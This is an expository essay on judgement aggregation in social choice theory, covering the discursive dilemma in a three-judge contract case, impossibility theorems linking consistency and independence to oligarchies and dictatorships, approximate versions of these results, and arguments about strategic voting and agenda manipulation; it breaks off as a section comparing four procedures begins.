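# The trade-off between consistency and independence in judgement aggregation

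## Voting on linked questions and the discursive dilemma

Judgement aggregation studies how groups combine their members' answers to several yes-or-no questions when the answers to some questions limit the answers to others. It is part of social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions. Courts, expert panels, company boards and legislatures all face such questions. It seems modest to ask that the group's answers be logically consistent whenever each member's are, and that its answer to each question depend only on the votes on that question. Majority voting on each question meets the second demand but can fail the first. The standard illustration is a breach-of-contract case before three judges.

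The court has to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the defendant is liable. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the first two answers are both yes. Those two questions are the premises, and liability is the conclusion. Suppose the judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
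| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge has applied the law correctly to what he or she believes. Yet the court finds, by two votes to one on each question, that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable.

The same contradiction can arise in larger groups. Let n be the number of voters (odd, to avoid ties), and let a, b and c be the numbers who accept both premises, only the first, and only the second. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) gives the exact condition for the contradiction: a + b > n/2, a + c > n/2 and a < n/2. Each premise has majority support, but only a minority of voters accept both. For example, an assembly of 303 members would reach the same contradiction as the court if its members split equally among the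 three voting patterns in the table.

### From appeal courts to a general problem

The phenomenon entered the modern legal literature through a different case. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, considered a criminal appeal on two grounds, a coerced confession and discrimination in jury selection. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third accepts neither. Each ground fails by two votes to one, although two of the three judges think the trial was unfair and would reverse the conviction if sitting alone. If the judges are asked instead whether the confession was admissible, whether the jury was properly chosen and whether the trial was fair, their votes form the same pattern of yes and no as in the contract table.

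In the same article, Kornhauser and Sager distinguished judgement aggregation from preference aggregation. Two people can both be right if one prefers meat and the other fish, but not if they disagree about which is healthier, and that disagreement gives each a reason to reconsider. Kornhauser and Sager held that courts aggregate judgements, so they doubted that social choice theory, which was built around preferences, was the right model for courts.

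Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, finds that the name "doctrinal paradox" first appeared in a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone, and the contract example in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). Surveys often trace the example to 1986 as well. In the 1993 paper, Kornhauser and Sager compared two ways for a court to decide a case. It can add up the judges' votes on the outcome, or add up their votes on each issue and then combine the results. For them, the paradox was that the two methods can give different outcomes. They held that neither is always better and that a court facing the problem should choose between them deliberately. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, notes that Vacca had published a similar example in 1921. Mongin also regards the French mathematician Guilbaud as a direct forerunner,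 because in 1952 he extended the theory of voting from preferences to opinions of all sorts.

Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, extended the problem beyond the courtroom. In Pettit's example, employees who own their company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious and the proposed measure would be effective. With three employees, the votes can fall exactly as the judges' did, with a majority for each premise and a majority against the sacrifice. Pettit preferred the word "discursive" because the difficulty arises wherever a group forms judgements on the basis of reasons, with or without a legal doctrine. "Dilemma" replaced "paradox" because nothing in the situation is strictly paradoxical. The group must either follow its members' votes on every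 question and risk contradicting itself, or reason from the premises it has accepted to a conclusion most members reject. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, agreed that the problem extends beyond courts, writing that it can arise in any group of three or more whose decision breaks down into at least two smaller ones.

List and Pettit (2002) then gave the problem its first formal model and its first impossibility theorem. They also shifted the problem from the doctrinal paradox, a clash between two voting procedures, to the discursive dilemma, a contradiction within a single set of collective answers that one can detect without deciding which questions are premises. They treated the legal doctrine itself as a further proposition, which the judges unanimously accept. Mongin objects that judges use a doctrine to get from issues to a verdict, and that it is not obviously another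 proposition to vote on. The objection has force for legal theory but matters less for the version of the model that follows, in which nobody votes on the doctrine and it only marks which combinations of answers make sense.

### The model

This version is the one that Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, uses. An *issue* is a yes-or-no question on which every member of the group gives an answer. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, keep the issues in a fixed order, and each voter's opinion becomes a string of digits. Judge 1 holds 111, judge 2 holds 100 and judge 3 holds 010. Three issues allow eight strings, but contract law excludes four of them, among them 110, a valid and breached contract without liability. The *agenda* is the issues together with the combinations of answers that count as consistent. For the court these are

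{000, 010, 100, 111}.

This is the two-premise *conjunction agenda*: the last digit is 1 exactly when both of the others are. (In much of the literature, List's survey included, "agenda" means the list of propositions up for decision with their negations, and a system of logic determines which combinations are consistent. Dokow and Holzman proved that the two descriptions cover the same cases.)

A *profile* is a grid of all the voters' answers, with one row per voter and one column per issue. The judges' three rows in the table are a profile. Since each judge may hold any of four consistent opinions, the court has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns each profile into one collective answer per issue. Issue-by-issue majority is such a rule, and it turns the profile 111, 100, 010 into 110. The definition allows the output to fall outside the agenda.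 A rule satisfies *consistency* if the collective answers are consistent whenever every voter's answers are. Majority voting on the conjunction agenda fails this condition, as the profile in the table shows.

*Independence* requires that the collective answer on an issue depend only on the votes cast on that issue. Equivalently, the rule splits into separate voting functions, one for each column of the grid: with m issues,

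F(X) = (f₁(X¹), f₂(X²), …, fₘ(Xᵐ)),

where X is the profile and Xʲ is its j-th column. To see what a violation looks like, suppose the court takes majority votes on the two premises and deduces liability from the results. On the original profile it finds the defendant liable. Now let judge 2 have a change of heart about the contract and move from 100 to 000. Judge 2 was against liability before and is against it still, so the liability column reads yes, no, no in both profiles. But the contract now fails by two votes to one, and the court finds the defendant not liable. The verdict on liability has changed although no vote on liability has. The rule is consistent on every profile, and it pays for this with independence.

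An independent rule may use a different voting function for each issue. For example, a court could decide the premises by simple majority but require unanimity for liability. A *systematic* rule is an independent rule that applies the same voting function to every issue. Simple majority voting on every issue is systematic. So is a *dictatorship*, which always returns the answers of one fixed voter, as when the court adopts judge 1's answers to all three questions in every case.

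The court's agenda is also *truth-functional*, which means that some issues, the premises, are free and the others, the conclusions, follow from them. A voter may combine answers on validity and breach in any way, and those two answers determine the answer on liability. An agenda with k premises therefore has exactly 2ᵏ consistent opinions, regardless of the number of conclusions.

Conjunction is only one way for premises to settle a conclusion. In an *xor agenda* what counts is whether the number of true premises is odd or even. ("Xor" is short for "exclusive or", the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".) Suppose the judges had to say whether the buyer kept a bargain, whether the seller kept it, and whether the two parties stand alike, both having kept it or both having broken it. The consistent opinions are

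{001, 010, 100, 111},

the strings with an odd number of 1s. Majority voting fares worse here than on the contract case. If the judges hold 001, 010 and 100, the majority answers are 000: neither party kept the bargain, and yet they do not stand alike. In fact any three different opinions from this set produce a contradiction, so three judges escape it only if at least two of them agree about everything. The xor agenda has a symmetry that the conjunction agenda lacks, since any two of its answers determine the third and any issue could pass for the conclusion. In the contract case, by contrast, someone who knows only that a judge denies both validity and liability cannot tell what that judge thinks about breach.

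### Rankings as yes-or-no questions

Condorcet's voting paradox, which dates from the eighteenth century, fits the same model. Condorcet observed that when voters rank three candidates, majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. These preferences form a cycle, so the group has no ranking. In the model, each comparison between two candidates is an issue, and a ranking is a string of answers to those issues.

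| | x above y? | y above z? | z above x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (x, then y, then z) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 (y, then z, then x) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 (z, then x, then y) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Six of the eight strings correspond to the six possible rankings. The other two, 111 and 000, are cycles, one in each direction, and majority voting has produced one of them. With s candidates there are s(s − 1)/2 issues, so four candidates give six issues and 64 strings, of which only 24 are rankings. Independence here is the condition that Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 book founded modern social choice theory, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of x against y to depend only on how its members rank x against y. However, the ranking agenda is not truth-functional. The number of possible rankings, six, is not a power of two, and a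 voter who puts both x and z above y has left the order of x and z open.

Condorcet came close to this description. He treated a voter's preference as accepting certain propositions and rejecting others, and Mongin points out that he called the propositions chosen by the majority an "inconsistent system".

The contract case, the bargain and the cycle all fail for the same reason, which List states in general form. Majority voting can produce an inconsistent result whenever the agenda contains three or more answers that are inconsistent together, although any smaller selection of them is consistent. "Valid", "breached" and "not liable" form such a set, because any two of them are compatible. If the voters split into three equal groups and each group rejects only one answer, different for each group, then every group is consistent, but two thirds of the voters accept each answer, so the majority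 accepts all three. The set "x above y", "y above z" and "z above x" produces Condorcet's cycle in the same way.

Rankings are a special case of judgements, but the reverse does not obviously hold, as List and Pettit (2004) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Treating the court's problem as an election between complete sets of answers would require each judge's full ranking of those sets, and a judge's opinion reveals only which set the judge puts first. The rest of the ranking has to be assumed. List and Pettit give the three judges rankings under which "no contract, but breach" beats every other pair of answers on the premises in a majority vote, so there is a discursive dilemma but no cycle. They also construct rankings that produce a cycle even though majority votes on each issue, based on the judges' favourite answers, give a consistent result.

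### An outright choice, or a matter of degree?

Replacing majority voting with another independent rule helps very little. For the conjunction agenda, excluding rules that give a fixed answer on some issue, the only rules that are both independent and consistent are *oligarchies*, which return yes on an issue exactly when every member of one fixed set of voters says yes. For rankings, Arrow's theorem shows that the only such rules that respect unanimous opinions are dictatorships.

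These results treat both conditions as all or nothing. A rule that gives inconsistent results on one profile in a million counts as inconsistent, just like a rule that does so on half of them. Majority voting in the three-judge court fails only when the judges hold 111, 100 and 010 in some order, which is six of the 64 profiles. It satisfies independence fully and violates consistency on fewer than a tenth of the profiles. Perhaps another rule could violate both conditions, but each by a much smaller amount.

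It is easy to construct a rule that is almost consistent and almost independent by changing a dictatorship's answers on a handful of profiles, but the result is still almost a dictatorship. Nehama asks instead whether any rule comes close to satisfying both conditions yet differs substantially from every rule that satisfies them exactly. If one exists, a group can nearly satisfy both conditions without handing its decisions to a dictator or an oligarchy. Otherwise, it must choose how much of one condition to give up for the other.

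## Why exact consistency and independence leave only oligarchies and dictatorships

Majority voting can contradict itself on the contract case, but perhaps some other voting rule would not. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that changing the rule does not help as long as the group treats its members alike and its propositions alike. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people and any list of propositions that includes two basic ones, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and the negation of each. In the court's case, P is "there was a valid contract", Q is "the defendant breached it", and "P and Q" stands for liability. They set four conditions:

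- *Universal domain.* The rule accepts every profile in which each voter's opinion is complete and logically consistent.
- *Anonymity.* The result stays the same if voters exchange opinions with one another.
- *Systematicity.* If exactly the same people accept one proposition as accept another, the group accepts both or neither. This holds across profiles as well as within one.
- *Collective rationality.* For every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation but never both, and it accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted.

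No rule meets all four conditions. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's decision on a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it. Suppose the number of voters, n, is odd. Three of them hold the judges' opinions (111, 100 and 010), and the rest form pairs in which one member holds 111 and the other 000. Then P, Q and "not both" have (n + 1)/2 supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it has rejected "not both", so it must accept "P and Q", and then it cannot reject P. If the number of voters is even, exactly half of them can accept "P and Q". That proposition and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither, and the conditions rule out both outcomes.

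List and Pettit conceded that systematicity is "undeniably a demanding condition". It requires more than applying the same voting function to every issue. The group also judges the negation of each proposition, so it must treat "liable" and "not liable" alike. Suppose a court answers yes to a question when all its judges do, and no otherwise. This rule is anonymous, applies the same voting function to every issue, and never contradicts itself on the contract case. But a single judge can bring about "not liable" and not "liable", so the rule violates systematicity in List and Pettit's sense. Anonymity matters less. List reports that Pauly and van Hees later dropped it, kept the other conditions, and proved that only dictatorships remain.

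### A proof for the conjunction agenda

If the group may treat yes and no differently, and may use a different voting function for each issue, some rules are both consistent and independent. The argument below finds them all by hand for the conjunction agenda. Its first half follows Nehama, and its second half uses the sets of voters with which List proves a more general theorem.

Let x be the column of votes on the contract and y the column of votes on the breach. Voters may combine their answers to the two premises in any way, so x and y can be any two columns of n digits. The liability column is then x ∧ y, which has a 1 wherever x and y both do. An independent rule applies one function to each column, say f, g and h. It is consistent exactly when

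f(x) ∧ g(y) = h(x ∧ y) for all x and y.

Suppose that neither f nor g always returns no, and let e be the column in which everyone votes yes. Then f(e) must be 1. If it were 0, then for every column y

h(y) = h(e ∧ y) = f(e) ∧ g(y) = 0,

so h would always return no. But f returns yes on some column x and g returns yes on some column y, which makes h(x ∧ y) equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so f(e) = 1, and by the same argument g(e) = 1.

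Now put y = e in the equation:

h(x) = h(x ∧ e) = f(x) ∧ g(e) = f(x).

Setting x = e gives h = g in the same way. The three voting functions are therefore identical, although we did not assume that the group treats the issues alike, and the equation becomes f(x) ∧ f(y) = f(x ∧ y).

A set of voters is *winning* if f returns yes when exactly its members vote yes. If S is the set of voters who vote yes in x and T is the set who vote yes in y, then their overlap S ∩ T is the set who vote yes in x ∧ y. The equation therefore means that S ∩ T is winning exactly when S and T are both winning. So the overlap of two winning sets is winning. Adding voters to a winning set also leaves it winning, because if S is winning and T contains S, then S ∩ T is S, so T must be winning as well.

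There are finitely many winning sets, so their overlap, M, is itself winning. Every winning set contains M, and every set that contains M is winning. So f returns yes exactly when all members of M vote yes, which is the definition of an oligarchy. The rule is a dictatorship if M has one member and unanimity if M is the whole group. If M is empty, the group says yes to everything. Conversely, every oligarchy is consistent, since the members of M all accept liability exactly when they all accept both premises.

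The proof set aside the case in which a premise is always rejected. If f always returns no, then h must too, and g can be any function. For example, a court that never recognises a contract and never finds anyone liable can decide about breaches by any rule and still be consistent.

With three judges there are 2⁸ = 256 possible voting functions for each issue, and so 256³ = 16,777,216 independent rules. Only 519 of them are consistent. Under 511 of these, the court always rejects one of the premises and always rejects liability. Under another, the court always accepts both premises and liability. The remaining seven are the oligarchies of one, two or three judges.

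### What other agendas allow

Very different rules survive on the xor agenda, whose consistent opinions are 001, 010, 100 and 111. A rule respects unanimity if the group adopts any opinion all its members share. In *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, Dokow and Holzman (2010) prove that the only independent and consistent rules on this agenda that respect unanimity are *parity rules*. Under a parity rule, the group fixes a set with an odd number of voters and answers yes on an issue exactly when an odd number of voters in that set do.

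Parity rules are consistent because every voter's string has an odd number of 1s. An odd number of such strings contain an odd number of 1s in total, so an odd number of columns have an odd count. When the judges hold 001, 010 and 100, majority voting gives the contradictory 000, but the parity rule gives 111, which is consistent. However, only one judge in three accepts each of those answers. If a second judge came round to one of them, the court would switch to no. Dokow and Holzman call this escape from dictatorship "narrow and unattractive". (Nehama does not require respect for unanimity, and this adds a few relatives of the parity rules that reverse the result on some issues.)

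For rankings, Arrow's theorem leaves only dictatorships. List and Pettit state it for at least three alternatives, with each voter ranking them all, possibly with ties. The rule must be independent, accept every profile of such rankings and always return a ranking. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so must the group. Any rule that meets these conditions has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences the group always adopts. Dokow and Holzman derive the version without ties, in which every issue has a yes-or-no answer, as a special case of their theorem.

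That theorem identifies exactly the agendas for which every independent and consistent rule that respects unanimity is a dictatorship. Whether an agenda is one of them depends on how its answers constrain one another. Take a set of answers that is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one of them is dropped, such as "valid", "breached" and "not liable". A judge who accepts "valid" and "not liable" has to reject "breached". So, given the rest of the set, "valid" implies "not breached", and we draw an arrow from the first answer to the second. An agenda is *totally blocked* if one can get from any answer to any other, including its own opposite, by following arrows.

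Suppose an arrow runs from answer a to answer b, and a set S of voters can carry a, meaning that the group adopts a when only they accept it. Let S accept both a and b, let everyone else reject both, and let all voters accept the other answers in the inconsistent set that produced the arrow. Each voter is consistent, because each rejects exactly one answer in that set. The group adopts the shared answers by unanimity and adopts a because S can carry it. To stay consistent, the group must also adopt b, so S can carry b as well. In a totally blocked agenda, any set of voters that can carry one answer can therefore carry every answer, whether yes or no.

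None of the contract agenda's ten arrows runs from a no to a yes. This allows oligarchies, in which a yes needs every member's agreement, so any one member can force a no. A totally blocked agenda rules out oligarchies of two or more, because a member who could force a no alone would also have to be able to force a yes alone.

Suppose the judges must also answer a fourth question, whether at least one of the two premises holds. Dokow and Holzman show that the agenda is then totally blocked and only dictatorships remain. An oligarchy of two judges fails, for example, when one accepts only the contract and the other only the breach. The court then rejects both premises but accepts that at least one of them holds, which is inconsistent.

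Total blockedness is not enough, because the xor agenda is totally blocked too. The agenda must also not be *affine*. An agenda is affine if it can be defined using only requirements that the number of 1s in certain positions be odd or even. Equivalently, adding any three consistent opinions digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0, always gives another consistent opinion. The contract agenda is not affine, since 000 + 010 + 100 = 110, which is inconsistent. The number of consistent opinions in an affine agenda is always a power of two, so agendas for ranking three or more candidates are not affine. Dokow and Holzman proved that dictatorships are the only rules left, for groups of every size, if and only if the agenda is totally blocked and not affine.

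The same conditions apply beyond courts and elections, for example when experts sort objects such as plants into families by judging whether each pair belongs together. Filmus (2026) notes in *Classification aggregation* that Fishburn and Rubinstein found that only oligarchies satisfy the conditions in this setting.

| Agenda | Totally blocked? | Affine? | Independent, consistent rules that respect unanimity |
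|---|---|---|---|
| Two premises and their conjunction | no | no | oligarchies |
| The same, plus "at least one premise holds" | yes | no | dictatorships |
| Two premises and their xor | yes | yes | parity rules |
| Rankings of three or more candidates | yes | no | dictatorships |
| Sorting three or more objects into families | no | no | oligarchies |

Total blockedness comes from earlier work by Nehring and Puppe, who proved a companion theorem for rules that are also *monotone*, meaning that a voter who comes to accept an answer can never cause the group to abandon it. Parity rules with three or more members violate this condition, and without them the affine exception disappears. Dictatorships are then the only rules left exactly when the agenda is totally blocked. Monotonicity is hard to object to, but Arrow did not assume it, and the proof for the conjunction agenda above does not use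 it.

Dokow and Holzman also point out that an agenda with two free premises and a single conclusion never forces a dictatorship. They suggest that this may be why List and Pettit needed stronger conditions to turn the doctrinal paradox into an impossibility theorem. Systematicity, which requires a rule to treat all issues and their negations alike, rules out the oligarchies. Non-dictatorial rules that respect unanimity then exist only on affine agendas and agendas where majority voting never produces a contradiction, and the contract agenda is neither kind.

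Filmus reports a refinement of Dokow and Holzman's result by Szegedy and Xu. If a yes-or-no agenda permits any non-dictatorial rule of this kind, it permits at least one of three small ones: parity among three voters, majority among three voters, or a rule for two voters in which some issues need both votes to pass and the rest need only one. So one can tell whether an agenda rules out every non-dictatorial rule, for groups of any size, by checking only groups of two and three.

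Researchers are still extending the exact theorems. Filmus's *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* drops the requirement that the group respect unanimous opinions, and Filmus has formalised the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. Nagai and Ono's *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) studies agendas in which every proposition is modal, meaning that it is about what must or may be the case. Nagai and Ono find that some of these agendas still force a dictatorship even when built from a single basic proposition, although one might expect modal propositions to constrain one another less than plain statements of fact.

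### Incomplete answers and restricted opinions

All these theorems assume that the group answers every question and that its members may hold any consistent opinion. Dropping the first assumption helps only if the group gives up a lot. List reports that if a group may leave questions open but must still accept whatever follows from its other answers, the dictatorships in the theorems become oligarchies of a slightly different kind, in which the group accepts what all the oligarchs accept and has no view where they disagree.

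More rules become available if the group only has to avoid contradicting itself. It can then demand a large majority for every answer, yes or no. Let k be the size of the largest inconsistent set of answers that becomes consistent when any one of them is removed. A threshold above (k − 1)/k always prevents contradictions. Fewer than one voter in k rejects each accepted answer, so if the group accepted all k answers in such a set, at least one voter would have accepted them all and been inconsistent. For the contract case k is 3, so a court of eleven needs eight votes for each answer. But the court may then reach no verdict. If five judges hold 111, three hold 100 and three hold 010, the court finds by eight votes that there was a contract and by eight votes that the defendant breached it, but only five judges favour liability and only six oppose it.

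The alternative is to restrict which profiles can occur. Suppose an odd number of voters can stand in a line so that, on every issue, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Then the voter in the middle is in the majority on every issue, so majority voting returns that voter's opinion, which is consistent. The judges in the original example cannot line up this way, but they could if the third judge held 000 instead of 010. The second judge would then be in the middle, and the court would find a valid contract but no breach and no liability. Whether real groups can be lined up this way is an empirical question, and List expects the answer to vary from group to group.

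### How much one bad profile proves

Under the original assumptions, the theorems guarantee only that any independent rule outside the permitted class gives an inconsistent result on at least one profile. With two premises and eleven voters, there are 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 profiles, and an inconsistent result on just one of them is enough to satisfy the theorem.

Some rules fail on only one profile. Suppose a court of eleven adopts judge 1's answer to every question, except that it finds the defendant not liable if all eleven judges vote "liable". This rule is independent, since the verdict depends only on the votes on liability. It is not an oligarchy, so it must fail somewhere, and it does so only on the profile in which every judge holds 111.

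Majority voting violates consistency on the same agenda far more often. Each premise passes on half of all profiles and the two results are unrelated, so both pass on a quarter of them, or 1,048,576. In 143,980 of these, at least six judges accept both premises, so liability passes too. In the other 904,596, more than a fifth of all profiles, the court accepts both premises but rejects liability. Yet the exact theorems do not distinguish between the two rules.

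The proof for the conjunction agenda relies at every step on the column in which everyone votes yes on a premise. With eleven voters, only one profile in 2,048 has that column for a given premise. If a group can tolerate a contradiction once in a few thousand decisions, it can ignore those profiles, and the argument that f, g and h are identical no longer works. The proof then leaves open whether some quite different and more democratic rule fails only on those profiles, which would make the impossibility a technicality.

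Arrow's conditions also no longer force a rule to be close to a dictatorship if the rule may occasionally produce a cycle. Suppose eleven voters rank three candidates, and the group ranks x above y above z, except that it reverses any pair that all eleven voters reverse. This rule is independent and respects unanimity on every pair. It produces a cycle only when all the voters put z above x but disagree about both other pairs, which happens on about one profile in 2,100. Yet it is not close to a dictatorship. Filmus uses a similar construction for classification problems and notes that the difficulty arises for rankings too. Such a rule is of very little use to a group, though, because it almost always returns the same ranking whatever the voters think. It is therefore close to the rule that always returns that ranking, which never produces a cycle, so the example does not show that the impossibility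 is a technicality.

There is also reason to think that the impossibility survives approximation. For eleven voters, the functions f, g and h have 2,048 values each, or 6,144 in all. The consistency condition places 4,194,304 equations on them, one for every profile, so a typical value appears in many equations. Each value of f appears in 2,048, one for each possible column of votes on the other premise. Changing it in a consistent rule breaks the equations in which the other premise passes, which is half of them under a dictatorship and fewer under a larger oligarchy. The value of h on a column without a single yes appears in 177,147 equations, and changing it breaks them all. The court with the odd exception stayed nearly consistent only because it changed the value of h on a unanimous yes, which appears in just one equation. Because the equations overlap so much, a rule that satisfies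 nearly all of them may not be able to differ much from one that satisfies them all.

That is not yet a proof, because the overlap leaves room for imperfect rules. Majority voting, for example, satisfies 78 per cent of the equations and is far from every oligarchy. The remaining question is whether a rule can stay that far away while satisfying nearly all of them, say 99 or 99.99 per cent. For rankings, Kalai and later Mossel ruled this out under certain assumptions, and Nehama and others have proved related theorems for truth-functional agendas. Nehama regards counting the profiles on which a rule fails as a way to strengthen the impossibility results. If every rule far from the permitted class fails on a sizeable share of profiles, a group cannot dismiss the contradictions as rare exceptions.

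## What each condition is worth, and what giving one up costs

The trade-off between consistency and independence matters only if both are worth having. If occasional contradictions did no harm, the court could keep majority voting, and if independence had no value, it could vote on the premises and deduce the verdict from them.

Consistency is the easier condition to defend. Suppose the court announces that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. The claimant replies that the court's own findings, together with the law, make the defendant liable, and the court cannot rebut this because it accepts every step. At least one of its three answers must also be false, whatever really happened. Nehama gives the usual justification, that a group acting as a single agent should meet the standards of rationality we apply to a person. A firm's decisions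 combine its board members' opinions, but the firm acts as a unit, and its credibility depends on whether others can expect it to behave coherently.

Independence is more controversial. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. If the panel adopts the median estimate of each, it gets 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, although the first two figures imply 2,756 billion. Dietrich and List ask why the panel's GDP figure should depend only on the experts' estimates of GDP, when their other estimates seem relevant too.

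Mongin and the legal theorist Bruce Chapman, who discussed List and Pettit's theorem in *Rational Aggregation* (2002), press this objection against independence in general. According to Nehama, they argue that independence removes the "discipline of reason" from collective decisions. The connections between issues are central to the problem, yet an independent rule decides a complex issue regardless of why the voters hold their opinions on it.

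*Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2014) gives an example in which identical votes on an issue seem to call for different answers. Six people vote on five claims, a to e, and on a sixth claim, that at least one of the five is false. In one profile, everyone accepts the sixth claim, four voters each reject a different one of b, c, d and e, and the other two voters reject a. Every claim has a majority, but the six can't all be true, so the group has to drop one. The natural choice is a, which has four supporters, while b, c, d and e have five each. In another profile, the four supporters of a accept all five claims and the other two voters reject all five. The majority judgements are now consistent, and the group accepts a. Exactly the same people accept a in both profiles, so no independent rule can give both answers. The paper uses the example against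 systematicity, but it also counts against independence because it compares a single issue across two profiles.

### What independence protects

The best-developed argument for independence concerns strategic voting. Under the premise-based procedure, the court votes on the premises and deduces liability from them, so the judges' original opinions (111, 100 and 010) make the defendant liable. Judge 3 disagrees with that verdict and can clear the defendant by voting against breach, contrary to his or her real opinion, which defeats that premise by two votes to one. Judge 2 can do the same by voting against the contract.

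A voter can manipulate a rule on an issue if the group's answer differs from the voter's own and the voter could reverse it by submitting a different opinion. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows that when voters may hold any consistent opinion, the rules that nobody can manipulate are exactly those that are both independent and monotone.

One direction is simple, because under such a rule a voter can affect the result on an issue only through their answer on that issue, and an honest answer already pushes the result the way the voter wants. For the other direction, if a rule violates independence, there are two profiles with the same votes on some issue but different collective answers on it. We can turn one profile into the other by replacing one voter's set of answers at a time. At some step the collective answer on that issue flips, although the voter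 whose set was replaced gives the same answer on it before and after. That voter disagrees with one of the two results, and could have avoided that result by submitting the other set of answers.

Independence alone does not prevent manipulation. Under a parity rule, a judge in the chosen set who wants a no, but whose honest vote would produce a yes, can get the no by voting yes. Oligarchies are both independent and monotone, so nobody can manipulate them. In the contract case, they are the only consistent rules with this property, apart from rules that fix some answer in advance. For rankings, the only such rules are dictatorships.

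A voter who can manipulate the outcome may have no reason to do so. Dietrich and List distinguish voters who care only about the conclusion from voters who care only about the premises, perhaps because the findings will set precedents. Judge 3 has no reason to lie about breach if they care only that the court gets that question right. The premise-based procedure is therefore safe from manipulation when voters care only about the premises, as advocates of deliberative democracy often expect people to do when they debate in earnest.

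If everyone cares only about the conclusion, the procedure gives the same verdict as a direct vote on liability. Judges who favour liability vote yes on both premises and judges who oppose it vote no on both, so each premise receives exactly as many yes votes as liability would have. Independence also cannot guarantee honesty when people want the group to adopt a judgement they do not believe. For example, the owner of an oil company may accept that carbon emissions warm the planet and still want a committee to deny it.

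So the argument from strategic voting is strongest when members care about outcomes. The objection from reasons is also weakest then, because members will give false reasons to a procedure that relies on them.

A second danger is that whoever sets the agenda can change the outcome. Our three judges find the defendant not liable if they vote on liability alone, but liable if the presiding judge adds the two premises to the agenda and the court uses the premise-based procedure. Dietrich (2006) shows in *Judgment aggregation* that independence prevents such reversals if the group decides each issue by the same voting function whatever else is on the agenda. Any rule that violates independence allows someone to reverse an answer on some profile by adding or removing other issues.

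However, this protection covers only the issues on which the group votes. Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose chair believes that prices will rise, although most of the board does not. The chair replaces the question of whether prices will rise with two others.

| | Will the economy grow? | Does growth imply rising prices? | Will prices rise? (removed) |
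|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The board accepts both new claims, which together entail that prices will rise. The chair has succeeded even though majority voting is independent. To prevent this, a group would have to satisfy independence for every proposition its answers settle, including those nobody votes on. In the 2006 paper, Dietrich proved that, unless the agenda is trivial, the only consistent rules that do this are dictatorships and rules that always return the same answers. The court would therefore have to give up even oligarchies to get full protection.

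In 2013 Dietrich reached a similar result by combining ordinary independence with a stronger form of respect for unanimity. This requires that if every member's answers imply some proposition, the group's answers imply it too. An oligarchy of judges 1 and 2 violates this when judge 1 holds 100 and judges 2 and 3 hold 010. All three think that one of the premises is true, but the court returns 000. Only dictatorships meet both requirements, except on very small agendas and those whose claims form a chain, each implying the next (such as "prices will rise by at most 1 per cent", "by at most 2 per cent" and so on).

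The objection from reasons also applies here. When the presiding judge adds the premises, the court learns that two of its members oppose liability for different reasons. Someone who thinks that reasons should count may see the new verdict as better informed rather than manipulated. But that defence covers only changes that bring in relevant reasons, so it does not help a group whose chair chooses the questions to get a particular answer.

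Nehama adds some practical reasons. A group may decide its issues at different meetings, or send different representatives to each, so nobody has all the votes. It may also have to choose its voting method before it knows which issues will come up. These considerations count more heavily against a rule that compares complete sets of opinions, because it has to wait for all the votes, than against some other rules. For example, a court could respect the link between its issues without deciding them at a single meeting, by voting on the contract in March and on the breach in June, and then deducing liability without another vote.

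Independent rules are also easy to describe, calculate and justify to the public. Anyone can check the answer on an issue by counting the votes on it. Chapman and Mongin's objection is strongest here, because a count shows how the court reached its verdict but gives the losing party no reason to accept it. "The contract was valid and you broke it" is a better explanation than "two of the three judges voted against you". Finally, Nehama suggests that there are often legal or moral reasons why a member's change of mind on one issue should not alter the group's answer on another. This is plausible for unrelated issues, but the critics deny that it holds for a premise and its conclusion.

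Nehama concedes to the critics that the impossibility theorems themselves count against independence, since they show that it conflicts with a more natural condition. He replies that his work "quantifies the tradeoff". Someone who agrees that a group should sometimes sacrifice independence may still want to know how much it has to sacrifice and how much consistency it gets in return. That question matters as long as independence has some value, and the arguments about strategic voting and separate meetings are enough to show that it does.

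### The three judges under four procedures

Groups that insist on consistency can choose from several procedures, and the judges' original profile shows how they differ. The *premise-based procedure* returns 111. The verdict on each premise depends only on the votes on that premise, but the verdict on liability depends on the votes on both premises. The court need not collect votes on liability, because they don't affect the result.

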